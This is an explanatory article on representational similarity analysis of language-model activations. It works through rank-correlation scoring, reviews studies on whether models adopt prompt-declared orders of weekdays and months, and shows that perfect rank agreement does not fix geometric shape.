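# Representational similarity analysis of language-model activations: what rank agreement shows about geometry, and what it does not

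## What is representational similarity analysis, and why does it compare ranks?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for studying how a brain or a computer model arranges a set of items internally. A researcher records the internal response to each item, computes how different the responses are for every pair of items, and compares this table of differences with a second table. The second table can come from another brain, another model, or a hypothesis about how the items should be arranged.

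RSA is standard in computational neuroscience, and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, have begun to use it on large language models. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) used it to test whether the seven weekdays keep their usual order inside a model when the prompt declares a different one. They call RSA uncommon in interpretability, where most researchers look at two-dimensional plots or fit small predictors (probes) to a model's internal states.

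RSA usually compares only the order of the differences, from the closest pair to the farthest, and discards their sizes. Neuroscientists had good reasons for this, mostly related to the difficulty of measuring brains, but only some of those reasons apply to language models.

### Activations and centroids

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and an activation here means the vector at one layer for one token. Gemma-31B, one of the two large models David and Fomin focus on, has 60 layers, so a 100-token prompt yields 6,000 activations. A researcher studying how the model represents "Monday" has to choose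 which of these activations to use.

Studies differ in which token and layer they take the activation from. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), another study of the weekdays, uses excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. It gives the model the last 16 tokens of each excerpt and keeps the layer-28 activation at the final token, which is the weekday. David and Fomin instead keep the activation at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the model's layers (layer 45 in Gemma-31B). Their prompts contain a question, such as what comes some number of steps after Monday, followed by instructions on how to answer, so the last token comes after the weekday. They chose this token because the model computes its next word from the activation there, after processing the rest of the prompt.

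A single activation carries much besides the day, such as the phrasing of the question and the subject of the passage. Researchers usually deal with this by averaging the activations for one item over many prompts, which gives the item's centroid. David and Fomin average over six phrasings and six step counts, for a total of 36 prompts per day. Every day gets the same 36, so the phrasing should contribute about the same thing to each centroid and mostly drop out of the differences between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* matches the contexts in another way. It puts each of the seven weekdays in turn in the final position of each excerpt and keeps the preceding text fixed, so any difference among the seven activations comes from the day, given that text.

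### The procedure on four weekdays

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the centroids for four days were Monday (0, 0), Tuesday (3, 0), Wednesday (3, 4) and Thursday (9, 12). These values are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

The next step is to compute a distance for every pair. The Euclidean distance between vectors $x$ and $y$ is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_m (x_m-y_m)^2}$$

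Monday and Wednesday are $\sqrt{9+16}=5$ apart. The cosine distance depends only on the directions in which the two vectors point from the origin:

$$d(x,y)=1-\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $x\cdot y$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of $x$. For Tuesday and Wednesday this gives $1-9/(3\times 5)=0.4$. For Wednesday and Thursday it gives 0, because both lie in the same direction, although they are 10 apart in a straight line, so the choice of distance matters. Monday is at the origin, so it has no direction and no cosine distance to anything. David and Fomin use the cosine distance after subtracting the average of all the centroids from each one (mean-centring). Neuroscientists often use the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two vectors. It equals the cosine distance once each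 vector has had the average of its own entries subtracted. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists the correlation distance and the Euclidean distance among the popular measures. The Euclidean distance is enough for the example.

The table of distances between all pairs is the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. With four items it has 16 entries. The four on the diagonal are zero because they compare an item with itself, and the other 12 contain each pair twice, which leaves six distances. In general, $N$ items give $N(N-1)/2$ distances, so the seven weekdays give 21 and the twelve months give 66.

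Then the researcher writes down the template, which is the dissimilarity matrix that the hypothesis predicts. If the days lie in order along a line, the natural template is the number of steps between them, $T_{ij}=|i-j|$. If they lie around a ring, the steps can go either way, so David and Fomin use the template $T_{ij}=\min(|i-j|,\,N-|i-j|)$.

The last step is to correlate the two lists. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank within its list, starting at 1 for the smallest, and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Equal values each get the average of the ranks they would occupy.

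| Pair | Measured distance | Rank | Steps on a line | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday–Tuesday | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tuesday–Wednesday | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monday–Wednesday | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Wednesday–Thursday | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Tuesday–Thursday | 13.4 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Monday–Thursday | 15 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Writing $r_p$ for the rank of pair $p$ in the measured list and $s_p$ for its rank in the template, the formula is

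$$\rho=\frac{\sum_p (r_p-\bar r)(s_p-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (r_p-\bar r)^2\;\sum_p (s_p-\bar s)^2}}$$

Both sets of ranks average 3.5. The numerator is 12.5 and the two sums in the denominator are 17.5 and 15, so $\rho = 12.5/\sqrt{262.5}\approx 0.77$. This is the RSA score, which ranges from −1 to 1. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from Wednesday and Thursday, which are one step apart in the template but farther apart in the data than Monday and Wednesday. The ties in the template account for the rest. The same distances score only 0.21 against a ring of four, in which Thursday and Monday are neighbours.

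In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, Hebart tells researchers to correlate only one triangle of the matrix and always to leave out the diagonal. The diagonal zeros are by definition the smallest values in both matrices, so they always agree. Here, adding the four zeros to each list would raise the score from 0.77 to 0.95 without adding any information about the days.

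A high score can also arise by chance. A common test, included in the toolbox of Nili and colleagues, reassigns the item labels at random and counts how often the shuffled data score at least as well as the real data. Four labels can be assigned to four points in 24 ways. Here, the order Monday to Thursday scores higher than every other order except its own reversal, which ties with it because both have the same template. Random labelling would therefore produce a score of 0.77 in 2 of 24 cases, or about 8%. No set of four items can get below that percentage against a line template, so four items can't meet the customary 5% threshold. Seven weekdays are still a small set, but they are enough for this kind of test.

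### Where the method comes from

The idea behind RSA dates to 1970, when the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed what they called a second-order isomorphism. They thought the relations among mental representations should resemble the relations among the objects represented, whereas an older view held that each representation resembles its own object. On their account, the representation of a square does not have to be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light.

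Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) turned this into a tool for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis*. Comparing a computational model of vision with a brain unit by unit requires knowing which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded neuron or patch of tissue, and usually nobody knows. The same difficulty arises between two people, two species or two recording techniques. Hebart's slides illustrate it with 674 electrodes in a monkey and 1,000 voxels (small blocks of scanned tissue) in a human, where no electrode has a counterpart among the voxels. But if the monkey and the human have seen the same pictures, the recordings from each give a table of distances among those pictures, and the two tables have the same rows and columns. Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed comparing the tables, and demonstrated the method by relating scans of people looking at objects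 to models of widely varying complexity.

The tables also make it easy to ignore differences in overall size. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, a tutorial, illustrates this by comparing the street plans of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. São Paulo covers far more land, but that alone does not make its layout different.

In 2014, Nili and colleagues released a free software toolbox for the procedure. It computes, displays and compares the dissimilarity matrices, and tests whether a model's matrix predicts a brain's matrix better than chance or better than a rival model's. They firmly recommended comparing matrices by rank.

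### Why neuroscientists chose ranks

The recommendation comes from doubt that dissimilarities between brain responses lie on a ratio scale, where a value of 4 means twice as much as a value of 2, as with lengths or weights. Hebart says this would require the features that make up a representation to add up linearly in the measured pattern, and the scanner's signal to respond linearly to neural activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen and not the firing of neurons directly, so twice the neural difference may well produce more or less than twice the measured difference.

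Nili and colleagues make the same argument from the side of the model. A computational model may predict the geometry in the neurons correctly and still make no prediction about how that geometry will look after the scanner has distorted it. Unless the researcher is confident that the model covers the distortion as well, a linear relation between predicted and measured distances is a questionable assumption. They therefore prefer to assume that the model predicts only which distances are larger than which. (They recommend Kendall's $\tau_A$, another rank correlation, when some models predict tied distances, and regard Spearman's as a good alternative otherwise.)

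Psychologists had a similar argument decades earlier. *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* records their dissatisfaction with the assumptions needed to turn judgments of "more similar" and "less similar" into ratio-scale distances. Methods that Shepard published in 1962 and Joseph Kruskal refined in 1964 let them skip that conversion and build a spatial map of the items using only the order of the similarities.

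Ranks suit this situation because they don't change under any distortion that keeps the distances in the same order. Squaring every distance, or taking its logarithm, leaves Spearman's correlation unchanged. In the four-day example, moving Thursday from (9, 12) to (90, 120) puts it 145 away from Wednesday instead of 10, but the six pairs stay in the same order, so the score is still 0.77. The Pearson correlation between the distances themselves and the template drops from 0.71 to 0.47. Using ranks helps if a nonlinear scanner stretched Thursday's distances, since the researcher wants to exclude that effect. But if Thursday really does lie that far out, the score doesn't reflect a striking feature of the data.

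Noise was another reason to compare ranks. Random measurement error nearly always pushes two points farther apart, and even identical responses appear some distance apart because a distance cannot be negative. Estimated distances therefore tend to be too large. Hebart points out that this doesn't matter if only their order is of interest. That holds as long as the noise is about equal for all items and independent between them; otherwise it can change the order too.

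The scanner problem doesn't apply to language models, because a researcher can copy the activation from the computer's memory, up to rounding, rather than infer it from blood flow. There is also no sensor noise, although a centroid still depends somewhat on which prompts went into the average.

Uncertainty about the template remains. The ring template for seven weekdays puts Monday and Tuesday 1 apart, Monday and Wednesday 2 apart, and Monday and Thursday 3 apart. But no theory predicts that a model should place Wednesday exactly twice as far from Monday as Tuesday is. Even if the days were equally spaced around a perfect circle, their straight-line distances would be in the proportion 1 to 1.80 to 2.25, because a straight line cuts across the curve. The step counts are a reasonable guess about the order of the distances but a poor one about their sizes, so it makes sense to test them with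 ranks. David and Fomin also cite the use of ranks as one reason RSA behaves well on vectors with so many dimensions. The case for using ranks in language models is now mostly that the hypothesis is vague, and a researcher with a more exact hypothesis can test the distances too.

### What "the weekdays lie on a circle" can mean

Papers on language models often say that the weekdays lie on a circle. This can mean stronger or weaker claims, and a rank-based score tests some of them better than others.

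The weakest claim is about order, that days fewer steps apart tend to lie closer together. A high RSA score against a step-count template is direct evidence for this, particularly if other orderings score lower. The claim doesn't specify whether the order is circular, with Sunday followed by Monday.

A claim about topology type is about whether the arrangement is an open line, a closed ring or a branching tree, which is roughly how David and Fomin define the topology of a concept. Seven separate points do not themselves form a line or a ring, so the claim concerns the path or network formed by joining neighbours. For weekdays, the line and ring templates differ in only 6 of the 21 pairs, those that are four or more steps apart on the line. Monday and Sunday differ most, at six steps apart on the line and one on the ring. Evidence that distinguishes a ring from a line has to come largely from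 these six pairs.

The strongest claim is about metric shape, meaning the arrangement of the points regardless of position, rotation, reflection and overall scale, so the ratios between distances matter. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle, the distances between days one, two and three steps apart have the proportions 1, 1.80 and 2.25. An oval, or a ring that bends out of its plane, has different proportions. The metric shape determines the order of the distances and whether the path closes, but inferring the metric shape from these requires further assumptions. David and Fomin acknowledge in their limitations that RSA captures rank agreement and not metric shape, so they base any claims about metric shape on other measurements.

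## How is RSA used to test whether a model follows a natural or an imposed order?

Researchers have compared the distances between a language model's activations with templates built from grammar or word meaning, with people's judgements of similarity, and with the distances in other models or at other stages of training. To test whether a model follows the natural order of the weekdays or an order the prompt imposes, a researcher builds one template for each order and scores the same activations against both.

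### What researchers have compared language models with

Scoring one set of activations against rival templates goes back at least to *Picking BERT's Brain* by Lepori and McCoy (2020). They asked whether BERT, an early language model, represents a verb together with its subject. They generated nearly 1,900 sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly", in which the noun nearest the verb is not its subject, and took BERT's vector for the verb in each. For comparison, they built three artificial vectors per sentence, each joining a standard vector for the verb to a standard vector for the subject, the other noun, or a random noun from outside the sentence.

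The distances among BERT's verbs had a Spearman correlation of 0.524 with the subject version, 0.478 with the other-noun version and 0.440 with the random-noun version. The random-noun correlation is probably this high because all three versions contain the verb itself, which was always "is" or "are". Lepori and McCoy therefore interpret only the differences between the scores. They conclude that BERT's vector for a verb reflects the subject more than it reflects the other noun, although the gap is under 0.05.

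RSA has been used to compare models with people for about as long. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019) applied it to language models, including BERT, and to people's brain scans. More recently, *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) used people's ratings of word pairs instead of scans. It studied the vector that a model assigns to each word before any layer has processed it. In the fully trained Pythia-12B, the distances between these vectors correlate at 0.56 with ratings of how similar two words are, as "car" and "truck" are, but at only 0.21 with ratings of how related they are, as "car" and "road" are. For GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the correlations are 0.59 and 0.50, so GloVe hardly distinguishes similarity from relatedness.

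Papadimitriou and Prince also used a grammatical template, in which words of the same part of speech have distance 0 and all others have distance 1. A high score would mean the vectors encode part of speech and little else, so they did not expect one, and they advise interpreting such scores by comparison. In a third comparison, they correlated 153 snapshots of Pythia from different points in its training with the final one. The most common words settled into their final arrangement first, while rarer words kept some of the arrangement from their random starting values.

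Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, followed a change from one template to another. They trained small models on artificial languages, the simplest of which combines two colours with four shapes, and each combination has a label of its own. One template puts two inputs closer together the more attributes they share. The other puts all inputs with different labels equally far apart, so a red circle is no closer to a red square than to a blue star. The correlation with the shared-attribute template rose early in training and then fell, and the correlation with the equal-distance template rose later, especially in the larger models. (They used Pearson's correlation, not ranks.)

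RSA can also compare two sets of concepts inside one model. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small Gemma model arranges words for water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", the way it arranges temperatures in degrees Celsius. They compared the changes between concepts, matching the change from icy to boiling water with the change from 1 °C to 100 °C. The two patterns had a Spearman correlation of 0.62. Half of this correlation does not depend on temperature, because two changes that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the labels are. When they shuffled the labels at random, the correlation still averaged 0.31.

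Cowley and colleagues justify using ranks by citing earlier work on cosine distance. That work found that when concepts are far apart in meaning, the size of the distance no longer tracks the difference in meaning, but the order of the distances is preserved. This reason for using ranks is unrelated to brain scanners.

### Redefining the week

David and Fomin use rival templates to study a conflict between the natural order of the days and one imposed by the prompt. The prompt places the model in a "REDEFINED calendar" where the normal order does not apply. It lists the days in a scrambled order, repeats the sequence to show that the last day leads back to the first, and explains that "k steps after" a day means moving k places along it. It ends with one of the 36 questions for each day and an instruction on how to answer. In the main condition, the model must answer immediately, without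 writing out any reasoning.

Both templates use the ring formula from the previous section. In the natural template, $i$ and $j$ are positions in the ordinary week, and in the imposed template they are positions in the declared order. Suppose the declared order takes every other day: Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. Monday and Tuesday are one step apart in the natural template and three steps apart in the imposed one. Monday and Wednesday are two steps apart in the natural template and one step apart in the imposed one.

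For the every-other-day order, the correlation between the natural and imposed templates is −0.5, so a model that arranged the days in a perfect ring in the declared order would score 1 on the imposed template and −0.5 on the natural one. For some other scrambles the correlation is positive, and over all possible orders it averages zero. David and Fomin draw ten random scrambles for each set of items and average the scores, so a model that fully follows the declared orders should have an average natural score of about zero.

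They test four sizes of Gemma-4, three sizes of Qwen-3.5, and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides weekdays, they use months, clock hours, signs of the zodiac and musical notes. When the prompt specifies no order, the natural ring scores about 0.6 to 0.8 for weekdays, months and hours, and about 0.3 for the zodiac. It scores below zero for musical notes, which they describe as a linear scale of pitch.

With a scrambled order in the prompt, David and Fomin report these averages:

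| Model | Days, imposed | Days, natural | Months, imposed | Months, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | −0.06 | +0.59 | +0.23 |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.06 | +0.58 | +0.31 |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | −0.03 | +0.54 | +0.14 |
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | −0.03 | +0.81 | +0.05 |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.24 | +0.46 | +0.38 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.60 | +0.19 |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | −0.01 | +0.71 | +0.12 |

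Llama-8B is missing from the table, but they give its imposed score as 0.08.

Gemma-31B's imposed score of +0.87 on the weekdays is close to the maximum of 0.94. The maximum is below 1 because the ring template contains only three different values, each shared by seven pairs, and 21 measured distances that all differ can't match those ties. The natural score of −0.03 is a separate finding, not a consequence of the high imposed score. When the two templates are uncorrelated, the squares of the two scores add up to at most 1, so with an imposed score of 0.87 the natural score could still be as high as about 0.49. Gemma-31B's scores for clock hours are similar, at +0.82 for the imposed order and −0.05 for the natural one.

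On weekdays, Qwen-9B instead followed the natural order, scoring +0.44 for it and +0.10 for the declared order. On months, it followed the declared order, scoring +0.60 for it and +0.19 for the natural one. Evidently the model can adopt an order from this kind of prompt, but something about the weekdays prevented it. It may have learned the order of the weekdays more firmly than that of the months in pretraining.

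David and Fomin say that the imposed score rises with size within each family, but it is safer to say that the largest model in each family clearly follows the declared order on both weekdays and months, and that the smaller ones are inconsistent. The score does rise with size for Gemma on weekdays and for Qwen on months. On months, however, Gemma's three smaller models score 0.59, 0.58 and 0.54, in order of increasing size, and on weekdays Qwen-9B scores lower than Qwen-4B. The smallest Gemma also has nearly as large a gap between imposed and natural scores on weekdays as Qwen-27B (0.66 against 0.68).

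Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because scores vary between analyses. Qwen-27B's imposed score on weekdays is 0.67 in the main comparison, 0.80 at the same layer in a test of different layers, and 0.56 in a breakdown by step count. The three analyses presumably used different scrambles or questions.

The choice of layer matters less. David and Fomin used the same relative depth in every model and did not tune it. When they scored every layer of the two largest models, the imposed order was weak or noisy in the early and middle layers and strong throughout the upper ones. Gemma-31B scored 0.86 at the chosen layer and 0.88 at its best layer, while Qwen-27B scored 0.80 and 0.91. Using a fixed depth therefore slightly understates the result.

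### Did the centroids move?

A sceptic might suspect that the days kept their usual arrangement and that the researchers merely gave the centroids new position numbers. David and Fomin test this by running the same days through two prompts, one with the natural order and one with a scrambled order, and scoring both sets of centroids against both templates. For Gemma-31B they found:

| Order in the prompt | Score against the scrambled order | Score against the natural order |
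|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | +0.84 | −0.04 |
| Natural | −0.10 | +0.87 |

The scores cross over between the two rows, which rules out mere renaming, because the rows would be the same if the centroids had stayed in place. The bottom row also shows that the natural order can appear at the last token, where it scores +0.87 when the prompt doesn't contradict it. If it never appeared there, a low natural score at that token would mean little.

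David and Fomin also scored the centroids from the scrambled prompt against all 5,040 possible orders of seven days, and the declared order tied for the highest score. A tie is unavoidable because starting the ring on a different day or reversing its direction leaves the template unchanged, so each order shares its template with 13 others. They counted 15 orders at the top, which is puzzling because the number should be a multiple of 14, but the extra one hardly affects the result. They also ran a permutation test, which the scores passed for all five sets of items in both large models.

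The crossover test does not show why the last token carries the declared order. The model is preparing its answer at that token, so the centroids might reflect the answers more than the days in the questions. The design partly prevents this by pairing each starting day with step counts from one to six, so that each of the other six days is the correct answer exactly once. If the model always answered correctly, the sets of answers for any two starting days would differ only because each set omits its own starting day. But Gemma-31B answered only 57% of such questions correctly when it had to reply immediately. If its wrong answers tended to fall near the starting day in the declared order, they could bring the centroids of neighbouring days closer together.

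Prompts without a question about the order are a better check. David and Fomin kept the redefined calendar but replaced the question with a bare mention of the day or a short story. The imposed score still exceeded the natural score, by 0.52 for bare mentions and 0.46 for stories in Gemma-31B, and by 0.41 for both in Qwen-27B. The models therefore arrange the days in the imposed order even without a question about steps. But the gaps were larger with the question, at 0.90 in Gemma-31B and 0.68 in Qwen-27B, so part of the effect may well depend on the task.

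### Words with no natural order

Weekdays already have an order, which the model could rearrange, but everyday nouns such as apple, river, chair and cloud have none. David and Fomin gave Gemma-31B declared orders of such nouns and tested whether the model's representations of them formed a ring. They used two measures instead of the plain RSA score. The first is the ring score minus the line score, which is positive when the ring template fits better. The second is the closure ratio, which is the distance between the last and first items divided by the typical distance between neighbours. It is about 1 for a closed ring and much larger for an open line.

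When the prompt gave only a numbered list of nouns, the score difference was −0.12 and the closure ratio was 2.7. Adding a statement that the last noun leads back to the first changed these to +0.16 and 1.06. When the prompt gave the order as a series of pairs ("River is immediately followed by Chair"), the same addition changed the difference from −0.27 to +0.31 and the ratio from 3.3 to 1.1. Gemma-31B can't have taken these rings from a stored order of the nouns, since the nouns have none. But a score difference of +0.16 means only that the ring template fits better than the line template, and both could fit poorly.

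In another condition, David and Fomin declared a family tree over the items instead of a ring, and the activations grouped the items by their depth in the tree. They conclude that the prompt can set the type of topology as well as the order.

They illustrate the reordered weekdays with two-dimensional plots in which the days form a loop in the declared order. The RSA score can't confirm the loop shape because, as they write, "RSA captures rank-agreement rather than metric shape".

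### When examples define the order

Earlier research had suggested that the natural order of the weekdays is hard to displace. In *ICLR* (short for in-context learning of representations), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed the seven days in random order on a ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of neighbouring pairs from it. They never stated the order, so the model had to work out from the pairs which days were now neighbours.

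They took activations from the weekday tokens and, for each day, averaged them over its appearances in the most recent 50 tokens. They then projected these averages onto their principal components, which are the directions in which the averages vary most, in decreasing order of variance. The first two components give the two-dimensional view that preserves the most variance.

With words that have no natural order, the new ring appeared in the first two components. In one example, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but lay on opposite sides of the ring by about layer 26, as the pairs required. With weekdays, the first two components still showed the ordinary order of the week, and the imposed ring appeared in the third and fourth. Park and colleagues conclude that the new order was present but could not dominate the pretrained one. Given enough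 pairs, the model still used the new order to predict valid neighbours on the ring.

### Why the two results differ

David and Fomin say two differences in method "plausibly account for" the contrast between their result and that of Park and colleagues. David and Fomin declared a rule and read the last token of the prompt, while Park and colleagues gave examples and read the weekday tokens. The two studies also used different models and measures.

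The measures alone could produce part of the contrast. Suppose the centroids form two perfect rings at once. In one pair of dimensions the days follow the natural order, and in another pair they follow the every-other-day order, in a smaller ring with 40% of the variance of the first. The squared distance between two days is then the sum of their squared distances in the two rings. Taking the natural ring to have radius 1:

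| Natural steps | Imposed steps | From the natural ring | From the imposed ring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.45 | 0.30 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.80 | 0.98 | 4.78 |

The totals rise with the number of natural steps, so the natural score is 1 and the imposed score is −0.5. The days would get the same scores if there were no imposed ring, although a plot of the third and fourth principal components would show the ring clearly. If the imposed ring is instead the large one and the natural ring has 40% as much variance, the imposed score is 1 and the natural score is −0.5.

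The RSA score depends on which order dominates the distances, and a weaker order can be present without affecting it. Park and colleagues might have found a low imposed score for their weekdays if they had used RSA. Similarly, Gemma-31B's natural score of −0.03 doesn't establish that the natural weekday order has disappeared from its activations, although David and Fomin describe the pretrained order as collapsing. They do report that, for one scramble, the first three principal components contained 88% of the variance among Gemma-31B's weekday centroids. A natural ring outside those components could account for at most 12%, so it would be faint.

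David and Fomin also tested the effect of token choice directly, by scoring Gemma-31B's activations at several positions from the weekday to the end of the sentence, with the declared rule in the prompt throughout. The days still followed the natural order at the weekday token, but followed the declared order by the end of the sentence. So a declared rule isn't enough to make the imposed order dominate at the weekday token, where Park and colleagues took their measurements. The choice of token could account for much of the disagreement, at least in a model as capable as Gemma-31B.

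The evidence on rules and examples is less direct. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) had models learn a grid of unrelated words from a random walk, a sequence in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. They measured the correlation between distances in the activations and distances on the grid, which is in effect an RSA score, and found that the activations reflected the grid. Then they gave the models examples of a simple rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked them to apply it to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%.

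That fits the idea that models handle a stated layout better than one they have to infer. But the result concerns the models' answers, which can change when the geometry doesn't. In another experiment, Lepori and colleagues put the random walk either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The grid was about equally clear in the activations either way, but the models were much worse at naming a valid next word when the walk was in the user's message. Lepori and colleagues describe representations learned from such walks as "largely inert". Their work is a reason to expect models to perform better with a declared order, but it doesn't establish whether a declared order also displaces the natural one more fully in the activations.

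The choice of model matters as well. Park and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. When David and Fomin gave the instruction-tuned version of that model a declared rule and read the last token, its imposed score was 0.08. The two changes they propose as explanations, whether made separately or together, did not make this model adopt the new order. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing an 8-billion-parameter model with models three to four times its size. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to give one large model both kinds of prompt, read both tokens each time, and use the same measure throughout.

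Two other studies from 2026 confirm that context can reshape a model's activations, but neither tests a context that conflicts with an established order. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the path of Gemma-2-27B's activations turns from one token to the next. As the model read a longer random walk on a grid, the path became straighter in the middle layers and the model got better at telling neighbouring words from others. On few-shot tasks, where the prompt consists of separate questions with answers, the straightening was inconsistent and did not track performance. This measure describes the path through a text, and a straighter path could go with many arrangements of the items. Xiong and colleagues found that models reorganise their geometry along directions that the context makes relevant,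 but David and Fomin describe that evidence as linked to behaviour only by correlation.

### Declared order or order of mention?

The declared order is also the order in which the prompt lists the days, so a model could track the list without changing how it represents the week. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that models do something similar. Zhou's prompts contained short facts, such as that Alice eats an apple and Bob eats a pear, followed by a question about one of them. Zhou examined the activation at the last token, as David and Fomin did.

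The activation there depended on whether the question concerned the first fact, the second or a later one. Average activations for each position in the list explained 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen2.5-7B, 49% in Llama-3.1-8B and 29% in Gemma-3-4B, when tested on names left out of the averages. Averages for each person explained none of it. In another test, two people shared the first fact, so the third person named was the subject of the second fact. The activation was closer to the average for the second fact than to the average for the third name in at least 96% of cases.

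Zhou did not test weekdays, but the finding may apply to them. If a question about Wednesday makes the model look up the first line of the list, and a question about Monday the second, the centroids could follow the declared order only because the days are listed in that order. Centroids arranged by line number would presumably form an open line, with the first and last days far apart. This arrangement would still produce part of the ring score, because the line and ring templates agree on 15 of the 21 pairs.

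David and Fomin argue against list position as an explanation because the first and last items end up close together. For the weekdays in Gemma-31B, the closure ratio was 2.09 with a bare list and 1.09 when the prompt stated that the last day is followed by the first. It was 2.19 when the prompt named those two days together without saying how they are related. List position therefore can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-31B. The evidence against it is weaker for Qwen-27B, whose ratio fell only from 1.96 to 1.36 and whose distances still fitted a line slightly better than a ring.

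List position could still account for much of the order within the ring, because both formats that David and Fomin use for declared orders, the numbered list and the series of pairs, go through the days in sequence. When they shuffled the statements for the tree, the score for depth barely changed. The weekdays could be tested the same way by shuffling the pairs. "Friday is immediately followed by Tuesday" means the same wherever it appears in the prompt, so shuffling should lower the score of a model that follows the order of mention but not of one that follows the declared order.

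## If the ranks match perfectly, is the shape determined?

A perfect RSA score does not determine the metric shape of seven weekdays, even if the measurements have no error. Several quite different arrangements of seven points have their distances in exactly the same order, so they all get the same score. But with very many points, the order of the distances can be enough to reconstruct the shape almost exactly. Mathematicians have proved this under conditions that seven to twelve centroids do not meet.

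### Changing the distances but not their order

Squaring every distance or taking its logarithm, as noted earlier, leaves the RSA score unchanged. The same is true of any function $g$ that always increases, because for any two pairs of items $p$ and $q$,

$$d_p<d_q \iff g(d_p)<g(d_q)$$

Every pair therefore keeps its rank, ties included.

Some of the resulting tables of numbers don't describe any arrangement of points. If Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday lie 1 apart on a straight line, their distances are 1, 1 and 2, and squaring them gives 1, 1 and 4. No three points have these distances, because the direct route from Monday to Wednesday would be longer than the detour through Tuesday. If we take square roots instead, some set of points always has the new distances, although it may need more dimensions than the old one.

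### Open lines with a perfect score

Seven days spaced one unit apart on a straight line match the line template $|i-j|$ exactly, so their score is 1. Taking the square root of every distance turns the line into a right-angle path, in which each step has length 1 and is at right angles to all the earlier ones. For example, the path could go east from Monday to Tuesday, north to Wednesday and up to Thursday. The step to Friday needs a fourth dimension, and the whole path needs six. By Pythagoras's theorem, days $k$ steps apart are at distance $\sqrt{k}$. This distance still increases with $k$, so the score is still exactly 1, although the path turns 90 degrees at every day from Tuesday to Saturday.

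The line can also bend within a plane. If the seven days lie at equal intervals around a semicircle, the distance still grows with every extra step, so this arrangement scores 1 as well. With the distance between neighbours set to 1, the three shapes compare as follows:

| Steps apart | Straight line | Semicircle | Right-angle path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.73 | 1.73 |
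| 4 | 4 | 3.35 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.73 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.86 | 2.45 |

The three belong to a much larger set of shapes. For example, for any exponent $a$ above 0 and up to 1, seven points can be placed so that days $k$ apart are at distance $k^a$, and the resulting path scores 1. The path turns at each day by an angle $\varphi$, where $\cos\varphi = 2^{2a-1}-1$. The turn is zero for the straight line ($a=1$), 90 degrees for the right-angle path ($a=\tfrac12$), and close to 120 degrees when $a$ is near zero and the days are almost equally far from one another.

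A right-angle path is a natural shape in a space with thousands of dimensions, because two directions chosen at random there are nearly always close to perpendicular. A model would produce roughly this path if something unrelated changed in its activations at each step of the week. A straight line would instead suggest a single quantity, such as position in the week, that grows by the same amount each day. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to change the day by adding a vector to the activation. On the straight line, the vector from Monday to Tuesday also leads from Tuesday to Wednesday, but on the right-angle path, adding it to Tuesday gives a point far from Wednesday.

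A two-dimensional plot may not reveal the difference between a line bent into a semicircle and a right-angle path. The first two principal components of the right-angle path contain 80% of its variance, and plotting them gives an arch much like the semicircle.

### Rings with a perfect score

Seven days equally spaced on a circle form a flat ring, where days one, two and three steps apart are at distances of 1.00, 1.80 and 2.25. A near-equidistant ring could have distances of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 for the same steps. Both rings score exactly 1 against the ring template.

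Points can have the second set of distances, but only in a space of at least six dimensions. This arrangement is close to the one a model would have if it treated the weekdays as seven unrelated words, all equally different from one another. The calendar order shows only in differences of 1% or 2% between distances, whereas in the flat ring the longest distance is more than twice the shortest. Both arrangements support the claim that Sunday is next to Monday, but only the flat ring supports the claim that the model arranges the days on a circle and does little else to tell them apart.

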